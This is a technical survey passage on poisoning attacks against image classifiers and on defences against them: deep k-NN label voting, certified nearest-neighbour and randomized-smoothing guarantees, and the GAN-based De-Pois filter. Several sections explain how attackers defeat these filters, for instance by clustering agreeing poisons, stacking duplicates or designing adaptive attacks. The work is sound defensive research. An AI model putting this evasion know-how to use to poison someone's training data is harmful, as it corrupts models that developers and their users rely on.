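| Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 74.6% |
| Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 74.5% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 74.5% |

In their text, Peri and colleagues put random removal at 1% for this experiment, but 10% fits the 84 poisons removed.

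With 50 poisons, the vote count requires only k = 99, but the team used 5,000, the number of CIFAR-10 training images in each class. Deep k-NN missed one poison, which did no harm because this attack needs dozens. One miss could be enough for an attack that works with a single poison, like the one on dogs and fish.

The figures show no loss of accuracy from discarding 0.6% of the clean images, since the same kind of network reached 74.5% in the original work when it trained on clean data. The defence still removes more clean images than there are poisons. Out of 50,000 clean images it discards 300, or six for every poison in a collection of 50. Peri and colleagues accept this because a poisoned model is worse than a slightly less accurate one.

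Sixteen attacks is also a small sample. A defence that failed one time in ten would still stop 16 attacks in a row about 19% of the time.

The distance rule did poorly because it treats each class separately. A frog poison need not be the most unusual image labelled "frog", since some genuine frogs lie further from the centre. The rule removed 1% of each class, about 50 images, so it could have removed every poison in a collection. On average, half of the images it removed from the poisoned class were clean. The neighbour vote also uses the labels of other classes, so it can flag a poison that lies among airplanes even when some genuine frogs are further from the average frog.

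### The test against the convex polytope attack

The second experiment imitates the common practice of fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a network already trained on a large dataset to a smaller one. Following Zhu, Huang and colleagues, Peri and colleagues used 48,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images to train the victim's network and another 500, or 50 per class, to fine-tune it. The defence had to clean only the fine-tuning set.

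The attacker knew the 48,000 images but not the victim's network. The team crafted 102 collections of five poisons and tested eight network designs. The attacker had used six of these designs to craft the poisons, though with different starting weights, and had not used the other two. As before, the team counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defence.

They also tried adversarial training, which removes no examples. The network trains on images with small changes designed to mislead it and learns to classify them correctly. Its features then respond less to the faint pixel changes that clean-label attacks depend on.

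| Defence | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Distance from class centre | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| One-class SVM | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% | 91.7% |
| Random removal | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training | none | none | 98.6% | 85.2% |

Deep k-NN stopped every attack on all eight designs. Adversarial training stopped nearly as many, but accuracy fell to 85%, compared with about 94% for the same designs without it. Deep k-NN therefore did better for a developer worried only about poison, though one who also wants protection against altered test images may accept the lower accuracy of adversarial training.

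Peri and colleagues were surprised by how well the distance rule did here after catching only half the feature-collision poisons. Its quota probably helped. The figures fit a rule that removes 10% of each class, or five of 50 images. In the ship class, those five were almost always the five poisons. In each of the other nine classes, the rule discarded five clean images, for a total of 45 of the 495 clean images, or the 9.1% in the table. A defender who doesn't know the number of poisons can't set the quota so exactly. The small class may also have helped, since 45 clean ship images include fewer unusual ones than 5,000 clean frog images.

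Deep k-NN discarded 4.3% of the clean images in this experiment, against 0.6% in the first. Peri and colleagues attribute the increase to the convex polytope attack, because most of the defences lost more clean images against it. For deep k-NN, much of the gap may instead arise because the network had apparently trained on the clean images it helped to judge in the first experiment, whereas the 500 images in the second were new to it. Networks of this kind fit their training images perfectly (Shafahi and colleagues reported 100% training accuracy), so almost every clean image in the first experiment would lie with its own class. A network that is right about 94% of the time on new images will place some of them among the wrong class, and the vote then discards them. A defender cleaning newly collected data should therefore expect a loss nearer 4.3%, and a larger one if the network is less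 accurate.

### Choosing k from the size of the classes

The vote count gives a minimum for k that depends on n, which the defender does not know. Peri and colleagues therefore base k on N, the number of examples in the largest class, which the defender knows, and recommend a value between N and 2N.

They arrived at this by varying k in the fine-tuning experiment, where N was 50 and n was 5. The share of attacks stopped began to level off at k = 10, twice the number of poisons, as expected from the count. Above k = 50, the defence stopped every attack on all eight designs. Test accuracy was highest for k between 10 and 100. It fell slightly above 100 and sharply above 200.

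They also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the discarded examples match the poisons. It is 1 for a filter that discards every poison and nothing else, and about 0 for one that discards at random. By this measure, the best values of k were between 50 and 100.

The upper limit on k follows from the same arithmetic as the lower one. If a clean frog's nearest neighbours are the N − 1 other images in its class, every vote is for "frog" as long as k is no more than N − 1. Any further neighbours come from other classes. If they all come from one class, they outnumber the frogs once k exceeds 2(N − 1). With 50 images per class, that happens at k = 99, where there are 49 frogs and 50 ships, say, and the clean frog is discarded. In practice, the extra neighbours come from several classes, so the damage builds up gradually as k rises. This is consistent with the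 slow decline in accuracy above 100 and the steep one above 200.

Setting k by class size lets the vote withstand many poisons. With k = N = 50, it can in theory withstand up to 25 poisons around one target, half the size of the target's class. For CIFAR-10 with k = 5,000, the limit is 2,500.

Methods for cleaning up annotators' mistakes usually use a much smaller k, such as 10 in Zhu, Dong and Liu or 500 in Bahri and colleagues. Annotators' mistakes are mostly scattered, whereas poisons around a target form a tight group that can fill a small neighbourhood. If the group is tight enough, no k meets the conditions of the guarantee that Bahri and colleagues proved. Deep k-NN instead uses a neighbourhood so large that the clean examples around the group outnumber the poisons.

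A large k also requires the classes to form large, well-separated clusters. If frogs fall into several distant groups, such as close-ups and pond scenes, the nearest 5,000 images to a close-up may include many from other classes. In *PIFC-CLD*, Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026) still list the need to tune k and choose the right layer for the features among the method's weaknesses.

### Copying the examples of small classes

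CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but most real datasets do not. Poisons are most likely to stay in the training set when the target belongs to the smallest class, because the votes against them come from members of that class.

Suppose the fine-tuning set has 10 frogs and 50 images of every other class, and five of the ships are poisons around a target frog. With k = 100, a poison's neighbours can include at most 10 frogs. Four more are the other poisons, and the remaining 86 must come from the rest of the data. Even if those 86 were a random mix, about nine would be clean ships. "Ship" would then get about 13 votes and "frog" 10, so the poison would probably stay in the training set.

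Peri and colleagues propose copying the examples of each class N/m times before the vote, where m is the number of examples in the class. Here that means five copies of each frog, or 50 in all. If these are all among the poison's 100 nearest neighbours, "frog" gets 50 votes. "Ship" gets at most 49, from the other four poisons and the 45 clean ships, so the defence discards the poison.

In the experiment with k = 2N, the defence without copying stopped fewer attacks once the frog class fell below about 70% of the size of the other classes. With copying, it stopped nearly all attacks at every class size tested. Copying also raised test accuracy by 8% when the frog class was very small, because the final model trained on a balanced set. It improved the filter's precision less, raising the Matthews coefficient only a little but making it steadier across class sizes.

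Each copy lies exactly on top of its original, so it adds a vote but no information. If the defender enlarges a small class fivefold by copying its examples, each poison in that class gains four copies at distance zero, all voting to keep it, and a group of five poisons becomes 25. Peri and colleagues tested only the case where the target's class was small and the poisons' class was full-sized.

### A feature space that no poison has touched

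In both experiments, the network that supplied the features had trained only on clean data, and the method depends on this. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all of a network's layers on data that included the poisons, the network ended up placing the poisons among the frogs. In that network's feature space, the poisons' labels would match their neighbours' and the vote would keep them. A defender therefore has to compute the features before training on the suspect data.

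Needing a clean network is realistic for a developer who already has a model trained on carefully vetted data and wants to add material from the web. It is much less realistic for a developer training from scratch on scraped data, who would have to get the clean network from somewhere else. The experiments also used a lot of clean data. The second used 48,000 clean images to help clean a set of 500, whereas other defences assume far smaller trusted sets.

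The 48,000 images showed the same ten classes as the 500. Zhu, Huang and colleagues designed this split to resemble the more common case of a network trained on a large general collection such as ImageNet and then adapted to a related task. Features from such a network may cluster less neatly, as Zhu, Dong and Liu found when they compared ImageNet features with features learned from clean CIFAR-10 labels. With looser clusters, a vote of 50 neighbours would discard more clean images and might miss more poisons. Peri and colleagues did not report results for such features.

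They acknowledged that the method depends on the poisons clustering in feature space, as happens in the two attacks they tested, and that it "may not be as effective if this initial condition is not met." They offered it as a simple baseline for testing more sophisticated attacks, and later attackers found ways around it.

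## When agreement with neighbours gives the wrong verdict

Relabelling and deep k-NN both treat agreement with the neighbours as a sign that a label is safe. This works only under four conditions. A poison's label must differ from the labels around it. Poisons must be too few or too scattered to outvote the clean examples near them. The feature space must place examples according to what they show. And the attacker must not have anticipated the neighbour vote. Attackers can break all four conditions, although the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

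### Poisons that stay within their own class

The attacks in the deep k-NN experiments put frog images close to a target airplane in feature space, or ship images around a target frog. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced a clean-label attack that does not depend on this closeness.

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss on a few examples. If an attacker could add the target airplane to the training data with the label "frog", these steps would push the network towards classifying it as a frog. Geiping and colleagues instead altered real frog images so that the steps needed to fit them point in nearly the same direction. A poison then has to resemble the mislabelled airplane only in its effect on the weights, and the method does not move the poison's feature vector towards the airplane's.

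The attack works when a network is trained from scratch, a setting where feature collision mostly fails. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images altered, it succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. When the team aimed for feature collision instead but kept the rest of their method, the success rate was about 1%. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images gave the attack an 80% success rate.

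The team then tested a filter that removes outliers in feature space. They altered 2,000 images, or 4% of CIFAR-10, all from the class that the attacker wanted the model to assign to the target. The poisons made up 40% of that class.

| Images removed | Poisons among them | Poisons expected from random removal |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 248 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 467 | 400 |

The last column assumes that the filter removed images only from the poisoned class, an assumption that fits the totals. Even the stricter filter left more than 1,500 poisoned images in place, three times the number that produced the 90% success rate.

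This result does not show how well a neighbour vote would work. In the feature-collision test by Peri and colleagues, the vote caught far more poisons than a distance filter did. Geiping and colleagues also measured distances in the victim's network, which had trained on the poisons. There, the poisons were distributed like clean images of their class, so a vote would probably keep them. In a network that had never trained on them, the altered pixels might still place some poisons among images of another class, and the vote would discard those.

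The vote can also fail when the target belongs to none of the training classes. Poisons around a frog image are outvoted by the neighbouring frog images, but poisons around a flower image have no such neighbours when the dataset has no flower class. *Bullseye Polytope* tests this with ten flower photographs as targets and "ship" as the attacker's intended label. At k = 50, deep k-NN stopped the attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, but the attack on flowers still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it required a k above 150, and the defence then discarded more than 70 of the roughly 500 fine-tuning images, including 45 clean ones.

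### Poisons that agree with one another

Suppose an attacker adds 500 backdoor images, all with the same trigger and the label "frog", and they form one tight group in feature space. Each has 499 neighbours that share its label. With k = 100, every vote is unanimous and all 500 stay in the training set. Under deep k-NN's voting rule, k would have to exceed 998 to remove them.

Even k = 999 is enough only if all the neighbours outside the group share a single label other than "frog". If the group lies far from everything else, its next neighbours may be an even mix of the ten classes. Every ten further neighbours then add one vote to each label, so "frog" keeps its lead of 499 however large k becomes.

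Backdoor images can cluster together if the network has learned the trigger, and the neighbour vote may then miss their false labels because those labels agree. In a network that hasn't learned the trigger, an airplane with a small square in one corner may still lie among other airplanes, so the vote would catch its false label.

Label flips can form a group without any trigger. Suppose 60 of the airplane photographs show seaplanes and lie together in feature space, and the attacker relabels 40 of them "frog". Within the group, each flipped photograph then has 39 neighbours labelled "frog" and 20 labelled "airplane". If the flips are evenly spread through the group, a vote among ten neighbours gives "frog" for about four in five of the photographs. Deep k-NN would keep most of the 40 mislabelled photographs and discard most of the 20 correctly labelled ones. The relabelling rule with a simple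 majority would change most of those 20 correct labels to "frog".

A larger k helps here. With k = 100, a flipped seaplane's neighbours also include 41 photographs from outside the group. If these are ordinary airplanes, "airplane" wins by 61 votes to 39 and the rule discards the false label. The 40 flips would make up less than 0.1% of CIFAR-10, so the share of poison in the whole dataset is a poor guide for choosing k.

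*Bullseye Polytope* gives the most direct measurements of how group size and k interact. Its attack places poisons so that their average feature vector is close to the target's. The tests used 50 targets and eight victim networks. In each case, the victim trained only a last layer on 500 images. The attack's success rates after deep k-NN had filtered the data were as follows:

| k | 5 poisons | 10 poisons |
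|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 49.3% |
| 2 | 24.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 46.8% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 26.5% |
| 18 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 22 | 0% | 0.3% |

Doubling the number of poisons roughly doubled the k needed to stop the attack. The defence did slightly worse with k = 2 than with k = 1, probably because the votes of two neighbours can tie, and deep k-NN keeps an example whose label ties for the most votes.

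With ten poisons and k = 22, the defence discarded all ten poisons and about 21 clean images. Discarding the images furthest from their class centres worked less well when there were many poisons. Against 25 poisons, removing the furthest 40% of images lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. Removing so many clean images left the poisons with a larger share of the training data.

### Features learned from the poisoned data

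In a typical attack, the defender has one suspect dataset and no clean network. The defender can train a network on the suspect data and take the neighbours' vote in its feature space, but the test is then partly circular, because the network may have learned to place a poisoned example near others with the same label.

The effect depends on the attack:

| Poison | Position in a clean network | Position after the network fits the poison |
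|---|---|---|
| Airplane with its label flipped to "frog" | Among airplanes, so the vote catches it | Closer to frogs |
| Frog altered to collide with an airplane | Among airplanes, so the vote catches it | Back among frogs |
| Airplane with a trigger and the label "frog" | Often among airplanes | With other images that carry the trigger, or among frogs |

Stopping training early can limit the damage, because a network usually learns common patterns before it memorizes exceptions. But a trigger that appears in hundreds of images is itself a common pattern, so early stopping is more promising against scattered label flips than against backdoors.

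A self-supervised network avoids the circularity for label flips because it learns from images without using their labels. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, used features of this kind for CIFAR-10 and warned that learning features from poisoned labels could reduce performance. For a task with dogs and fish, they used a network trained on ImageNet with every dog and fish image removed, so its features could not reflect any flipped dog or fish label.

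Self-supervised learning gives no such protection when the attacker has altered the images, because the feature network also learns from the trigger or faint pixel changes. A network trained elsewhere avoids this only if its training data were clean. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) used hand-designed image features for their main experiments because a pretrained network might be poisoned. When they used CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, they stated the assumption that nobody had poisoned it.

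Another disadvantage of a public feature network is that the attacker can download it too. *Bullseye Polytope* reports a benchmark with no cleaning step in which its attack succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker had the victim's exact feature network. The attack succeeded in 10% of trials against a network of the same design with different weights, and in 6% to 9% against four other designs. Small changes to an image can place it precisely in a known feature space, but the placement carries over poorly to an unknown one.

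Cleaning the data with a private network that the attacker has never seen has no obvious drawback against label flips, but it can let clean-label poison through if the defender then trains a different network. Suppose an altered frog has nearly the same features as the target airplane in the network that the defender will train, but the features of an ordinary frog in the network that does the cleaning. The vote keeps the frog, and the attack goes ahead. Peri and colleagues avoided this by filtering in the feature space of the network they were protecting. Voting in both feature spaces, and discarding any example that fails in either, would cover both cases but remove more clean examples.

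### Attackers who plan for the cleaning step

Peri and colleagues tested two attacks, neither of which was designed to pass a neighbour vote. *Bullseye Polytope* also assumes the attacker does not know about the defence, but notes that adding poisons close to the existing ones could help the group survive. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test.

Koh and colleagues made this kind of attack on linear classifiers in 2018. They gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The defender removed the 5% of each class that looked most anomalous, using one of five detectors:

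- distance from the class centre
- distance from the centre along the line that joins the two class centres
- loss under a model trained on all the data
- distance from the few directions in which the data vary most
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29% whichever detector was used, much as it had for the spam filter. Older attacks designed without the defences in mind all failed against them.

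The team proved that an attacker on a two-class support vector machine can concentrate all the poison at two points, one for each class, without weakening the attack. This defeats the nearest-neighbour detector, because a poisoned point with dozens of copies at the same spot has a fifth-nearest neighbour at distance zero. The team found that their attacks would have worked equally well if the detector had been absent.

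That detector measures distance and ignores labels, so its failure does not directly show that a label vote would fail. But copies of a poisoned point share a label, so they would support each other in a vote. In a training set of 10,000 clean examples, 3% poison split evenly between two points gives two stacks of 150. Each copy has 149 neighbours with its own label, so a vote could remove it only if k were at least 299, even if every other neighbour had the opposite label. A defender could remove exact duplicates before the vote, but an attacker could then make each copy slightly different.

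The attacks worked better on some datasets than on others. With 3% poison, one of the team's three methods raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, but had no appreciable effect on a task of telling apart handwritten 1s and 7s. Koh and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that the number of dimensions and the separation between classes may explain such differences. A defence that works on well-separated digits may therefore fail on text.

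An attacker can also interfere with the votes on other people's examples. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, studied this for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the most common label among its neighbours. The attacker knew the training data and inserted examples to change the labels the classifier gave to 50 chosen inputs. Ten insertions changed more than half of these labels, both on handwritten digits with 10,000 training examples and on motion-sensor recordings with 6,000.

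One inserted point can affect many inputs because it only has to be closer to each of them than their current nearest neighbour, which is often possible in high dimensions. On randomly generated data with ten chosen inputs, the best single insertion affected 27% of them in two dimensions and all of them in 32 dimensions.

Vartanian and colleagues also proved that finding the best attack is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. This does not protect the defender much, because an approximate method worked well in their experiments.

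An attacker could use the same interference to make a cleaning step discard clean data, for example by inserting examples near some unusual frogs. The experiments do not show how well this would work. On the real datasets, the classifier used only the nearest neighbour, so one insertion was enough to replace that neighbour. With a vote of k neighbours, the attacker may need as many as k/2 insertions to change one result, or 2,500 for k = 5,000. An example near the boundary between two classes may need far fewer, because its vote is already close.

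Reducing the digit images from 784 dimensions to 32 lowered the attacker's success by 12% to 26%, depending on the number of insertions, and raised the classifier's error on clean data only from 10.2% to 10.3%. On the sensor data, reducing dimensions lowered the attacker's success by 8% to 11% but raised the error more, from 8.7% to 11.1%. It may also help with feature vectors that have hundreds or thousands of entries, provided that it does not merge the classes.

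### Which premises newer detectors repair

Neighbour-based detectors from 2026 mostly try to improve the features or the way they use the neighbours' vote. *SEI-SHIELD*, the method for radio transmitters, uses features that don't depend on labels, so they remain trustworthy when the labels are wrong, but an attacker who alters the signals can still affect them.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, Relabeler, checks an example a second time only when its label disagrees with those of its neighbours. This protects clean examples from a wrong vote, but a poisoned example that agrees with its neighbours never gets the second check. The method therefore still depends on poisoned examples having different labels from their neighbours.

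*An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* sets k to the square root of the class size, which helps small classes but leaves large ones open to groups of poisons. For a class of 5,000, k is 71, so by the same vote count as before, 37 poisons close together could survive. With the much larger k used in deep k-NN, clean neighbours could outvote them.

*Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* depends less on any one assumption because it combines the vote with seven other detectors. One of the others might still flag a poison that agrees with its neighbours. However, the attack by Koh and colleagues evaded five detectors of different kinds, so using several does not guarantee protection against an attacker who knows them all. The three methods other than *SEI-SHIELD* were developed for label noise, and success against labelling mistakes does not show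 that they would withstand an adaptive attack.

### What a vote can guarantee

The results so far come from tests against particular attacks, and a stronger attack could overturn them. A certificate is a proof that a prediction would stay the same whatever an attacker did within a stated limit, such as changing at most 16 training examples.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers have a simple certificate, which Jia and colleagues derived. Let a be the label with the most votes for a test input, with s_a votes, and b the runner-up, with s_b. At worst, changing one training example replaces a neighbour that voted for a with one that votes for b, so the gap shrinks by two. The prediction therefore stays at a if the attacker adds, removes or alters no more than

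⌈(s_a − s_b + t)/2⌉ − 1

training examples. The brackets mean rounding up, and t is 1 if a tie between a and b goes to a, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 40 of 50 neighbours are labelled "airplane", 6 "frog" and 4 something else, and that a tie would go to "frog". The formula gives ⌈34/2⌉ − 1 = 16. After 16 changes the vote could be as close as 24 to 22, and "airplane" would still win. A seventeenth change could tie the vote at 23, and "frog" would win. The proof does not depend on where the attacker places the poisons or what they look like, so it also covers groups of poisons and adaptive attacks. It does assume that the attacker cannot change the feature space.

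Researchers usually summarize such proofs with certified accuracy, a lower limit on accuracy after the worst possible attack of a given size. Jia and colleagues compared their certificates with two methods that train many classifiers on different parts of the data and let them vote. One altered example can corrupt several of those classifiers, but it can change only one vote in a nearest-neighbour method. With 1,000 poisoned examples among the handwritten digits, the certified accuracy of a nearest-neighbour method was 22.9% higher than that of one multi-classifier method and 40.8% higher than that of the other.

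The method that achieved this counts every training example within a fixed radius instead of a fixed number of neighbours, which allows a stronger proof covering several test inputs together. An attacker who could change the prediction for either of two inputs may not have enough poisons to change both. Certifying each input separately would count both predictions as vulnerable, but the joint proof can show that at least one will stay the same. On the digits with 1,000 poisons, it raised certified accuracy by 15.1%.

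Good features increase the gap between the top two labels, which strengthens the certificate. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned examples, switching to CLIP features raised the certified accuracy of the k-nearest-neighbour classifier by 43.0%. A smaller k gave higher accuracy without an attack, but made certified accuracy fall faster as the number of poisons grew.

### Why the guarantee does not extend to a network trained on cleaned data

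For three reasons, the certificate does not show that a network is equally safe when a nearest-neighbour vote has cleaned its training data.

The certificate applies to inputs whose position the attacker does not control. It could show, for example, that 16 poisons cannot make the vote discard a particular clean frog image. But it cannot guarantee that the vote will discard a poison, because the attacker chooses the poison's position and label. A poison labelled "frog" in a region full of frog images passes the vote by a wide margin.

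Any poison that survives can change weights that all of the network's predictions depend on, whereas in a nearest-neighbour classifier it would have at most one vote on each prediction. The effect can be large. In the experiment with dogs and fish, a single poison was enough for the attack to succeed every time.

Cleaning can also multiply the number of changes. Suppose 200 genuine frogs each stay in the training set by one vote, 25 to 24. A single inserted airplane that becomes a neighbour of all 200 could displace one "frog" vote for each, causing the cleaning step to discard them all. The attacker has changed one example, but the cleaned dataset differs by up to 201. A proof that the training method tolerates 50 changes would not cover this attack. Certifying the whole process would require a limit on how much each poison can change the cleaned data, as well as a guarantee for the training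 that follows.

### Certifying a classifier against label flips

Rosenfeld and colleagues addressed label flipping more directly, by making the trained classifier insensitive to a limited number of false labels rather than trying to find them. Their method is a form of randomized smoothing, which adds random noise and takes the most common result.

For two classes, the idea is as follows:

1. Flip each training label at random with a small probability q.
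2. Train a classifier on the result and record its prediction for the test input.
3. Consider every possible pattern of random flips, weighted by its probability, and output the more common prediction. Let p be its share.

If an attacker flips r labels before this process starts, the random noise partly hides the difference, because many of the noisy datasets could have come from either version. The output therefore cannot change as long as

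r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q))].

With p = 0.99, this allows 4 flips when q = 0.3 and none when q = 0.1. More noise hides the attacker's flips better, but it also makes the classifiers less accurate, which tends to lower p. A more elaborate calculation certifies about twice as many flips.

Training a classifier for every pattern of flips would be impossible, so the team used a linear classifier on fixed features, fitted by least squares. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they could calculate a safe lower limit for p without training any noisy classifiers.

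On the dog and fish photographs, with 1,800 training images, flipping 23 well-chosen labels changed more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions. The smoothed classifier was provably correct on 81.3% of test images against any 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips and stayed above the 10% expected from guessing up to 427 flips, just under 1% of the training labels. Smoothing reduced accuracy on clean data. On the task with the digits 1 and 7, it was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for the undefended model.

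These guarantees hold even if the attacker chooses a different set of flips for each test image, which makes them stronger than a limit on average error. But they cover only label changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method also defends against clean-label poison, since altering an image until its features no longer fit its label resembles changing the label. However, the proof assumes that the training images are unchanged, and altering an image would also change the weights in the sum.

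The guarantee also requires features that do not depend on the suspect labels, so it does not cover a network that trains all its layers on those labels. A defender who first relabels the data by a neighbour vote cannot keep the same certificate either. One flipped label can change the votes on several other examples, so the certified number would apply to the labels that differ after relabelling, and an attacker could cause that many differences by flipping fewer labels.

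## Using a GAN to score and reject training examples

A neighbour vote compares each example with others from the same suspect dataset, so poisoned examples with matching labels can keep each other in the training set. A filter can avoid this by learning from a trusted set what clean data looks like, then scoring each suspect example on its own. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a filter of this kind built from GANs. How these networks are trained determines what the score can detect.

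### Two networks trained against each other

A GAN consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial example G(z), such as a small image. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an example x is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each side's progress forces the other to improve, until the forgeries look exactly like real money.

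The objective is

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E means an average, taken over real examples in the first term and over random z in the second. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise this sum and adjusting G to lower it. A discriminator that gives every real image 0.9 and every generated image 0.2 achieves log 0.9 + log 0.8 ≈ −0.33. One that gives everything 0.5 achieves only about −1.39.

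Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best discriminator for a given generator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data(x) and p_g(x) measure how common x is among real and generated examples. If an image is three times as common among real examples, D* is 0.75. If the generator reproduces the real data perfectly, D* is 0.5 everywhere.

A plain discriminator is an unreliable poison detector. As the generator improves, the discriminator's scores differ less between examples. The discriminator also learns to separate real images from generated ones, but a poison is usually a real photograph with a false label or faint alterations. If a poison resembles neither the real nor the generated data, the formula for the optimal discriminator doesn't determine its score.

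### Adding the label

To detect a flipped label, a network has to judge the image and its label together. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave the label y to both networks as an extra input:

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x | y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z | y) | y))].

The generator now has to produce an image that matches the label, and the discriminator estimates how likely the image is to be real given that label. On handwritten digits, the generator produced digits that matched the labels it was given. Mirza and Osindero presented this as a proof of concept because their model did worse than an unconditional GAN on the measure they used.

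A conditional discriminator could in principle give a low score to an airplane labelled "frog". But if the training data are clean, every real image has its correct label, so the discriminator is never directly trained to reject a real airplane photograph labelled "frog". It can learn to do so only indirectly, when the generator is given the label "frog" and produces something that looks like an airplane, which a good generator rarely does. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a conditional GAN detects flipped labels.

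### A critic in place of a probability

GANs are hard to train, partly because the discriminator may give the generator too little guidance. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with real data on one vertical line and generated data on a parallel line. The measure of difference underlying the original GAN objective is log 2 whether the lines are far apart or almost touching, so it does not indicate which way the generator should move the generated data.

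They replaced it with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If one distribution is a pile of earth and the other is the shape the pile should take, the distance is the least work needed to reshape the pile, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. For the two lines, the distance is the gap between them, so it shrinks steadily as the generated data approach the real data.

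Computing the distance directly is impractical, but it has an equivalent form:

W = max over f of E[f(x)] for real x − E[f(x)] for generated x,

where f can be any function that gives each example a score, provided that the scores of two examples never differ by more than the distance between the examples. A neural network takes the place of f. Arjovsky and colleagues call it a critic because it assigns a score instead of a probability.

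Suppose all the real data lie at 3 on a number line and all the generated data at 0. The function f(x) = x gives average scores of 3 and 0, which differ by the correct distance, 3. The function f(x) = x + 100 gives average scores of 103 and 100, which also differ by 3. The distance is a property of the two distributions, but a single example's score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

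The limit on how fast scores may change needs enforcing during training. Arjovsky and colleagues forced every weight of the critic to stay within a narrow range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, while calling this a "clearly terrible" method. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that it produced critics that were too simple, and used a penalty instead. Their critic minimizes

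E[D(x̃)] − E[D(x)] + λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²],

where x̃ is a generated example, x a real one, and x̂ a random point on the straight line between them. The first two terms push the scores of real examples up and those of generated examples down. The gradient ∇D(x̂) shows how steeply the score changes at x̂, and the last term penalizes any steepness other than 1. With λ = 10, the value used in the experiments, a steepness of 1.2 costs 10 × 0.2² = 0.4.

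The penalty made training much more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs, once with the penalized critic and once with the original objective. At a moderate threshold for image quality, 147 designs succeeded only with the penalized critic, 42 succeeded with both, and none succeeded only with the original objective.

### From a small trusted set to a filter

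De-Pois combines these parts in three steps:

1. A conditional GAN learns from the trusted set and generates synthetic examples, enough to bring the total up to the size of the original dataset.
2. A second GAN, which combines label conditioning with the penalized critic, trains on the trusted and synthetic examples together. The defender then keeps its critic, which Chen and colleagues call the mimic model.
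3. The critic scores every suspect example together with its label. The defender discards the examples that score below a threshold and trains the real model, called the target model, on the rest.

For CIFAR-10, the first step adds 40,000 synthetic images to the default trusted set of 10,000, so four fifths of the critic's examples of clean images come from another network.

Chen and colleagues add a third network, the authenticator, to the first GAN to improve the synthetic examples. The authenticator predicts the label of each synthetic example, and its error becomes part of the training objective. It is an ordinary classifier for images and a regression model for tasks that predict a number, such as a house price. Training alternates between generating examples and updating the networks on a mix of trusted and generated examples. It stops when the weights barely change.

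The authenticator made the synthetic images more realistic. They scored 15.2 on a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, compared with 51.0 for a conditional GAN without the authenticator. Real images scored 2.1. The critic in the second step is nevertheless trained on the synthetic images as if they were real, so it learns their flaws as features of clean data.

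Chen and colleagues also tested simpler versions of De-Pois. The authenticator raised the filter's accuracy by at least 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing a plain GAN with the conditional, penalized critic raised it by at least 0.05.

### What the critic's score means

The test implemented in *De-Pois* keeps or rejects each example solely by comparing the critic's score with the threshold, without using the target model. The abstract instead describes a defence that finds poison "by comparing the prediction differences" between the target model and the mimic model, which imitates the target model as it would be if trained on clean data.

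A target model for CIFAR-10 takes an image and predicts one of ten classes, whereas the critic takes an image with its label and outputs one number for how well the pair fits the critic's training data. Because the critic doesn't imitate the target model's predictions, it cannot show which examples would change them. De-Pois is therefore an anomaly detector of the general kind that Koh and colleagues describe, with a learned score s(x, y). The defender can run it before training any target model on the suspect data, which is a practical advantage.

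Chen and colleagues interpret the score as the Wasserstein distance between a generated sample and a real one. But the Wasserstein distance is defined between two distributions and cannot be negative, whereas the average score on CIFAR-10 was −0.57. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) points out that a critic trained with the gradient penalty does not necessarily estimate the Wasserstein distance, so even the difference between average scores may not equal it.

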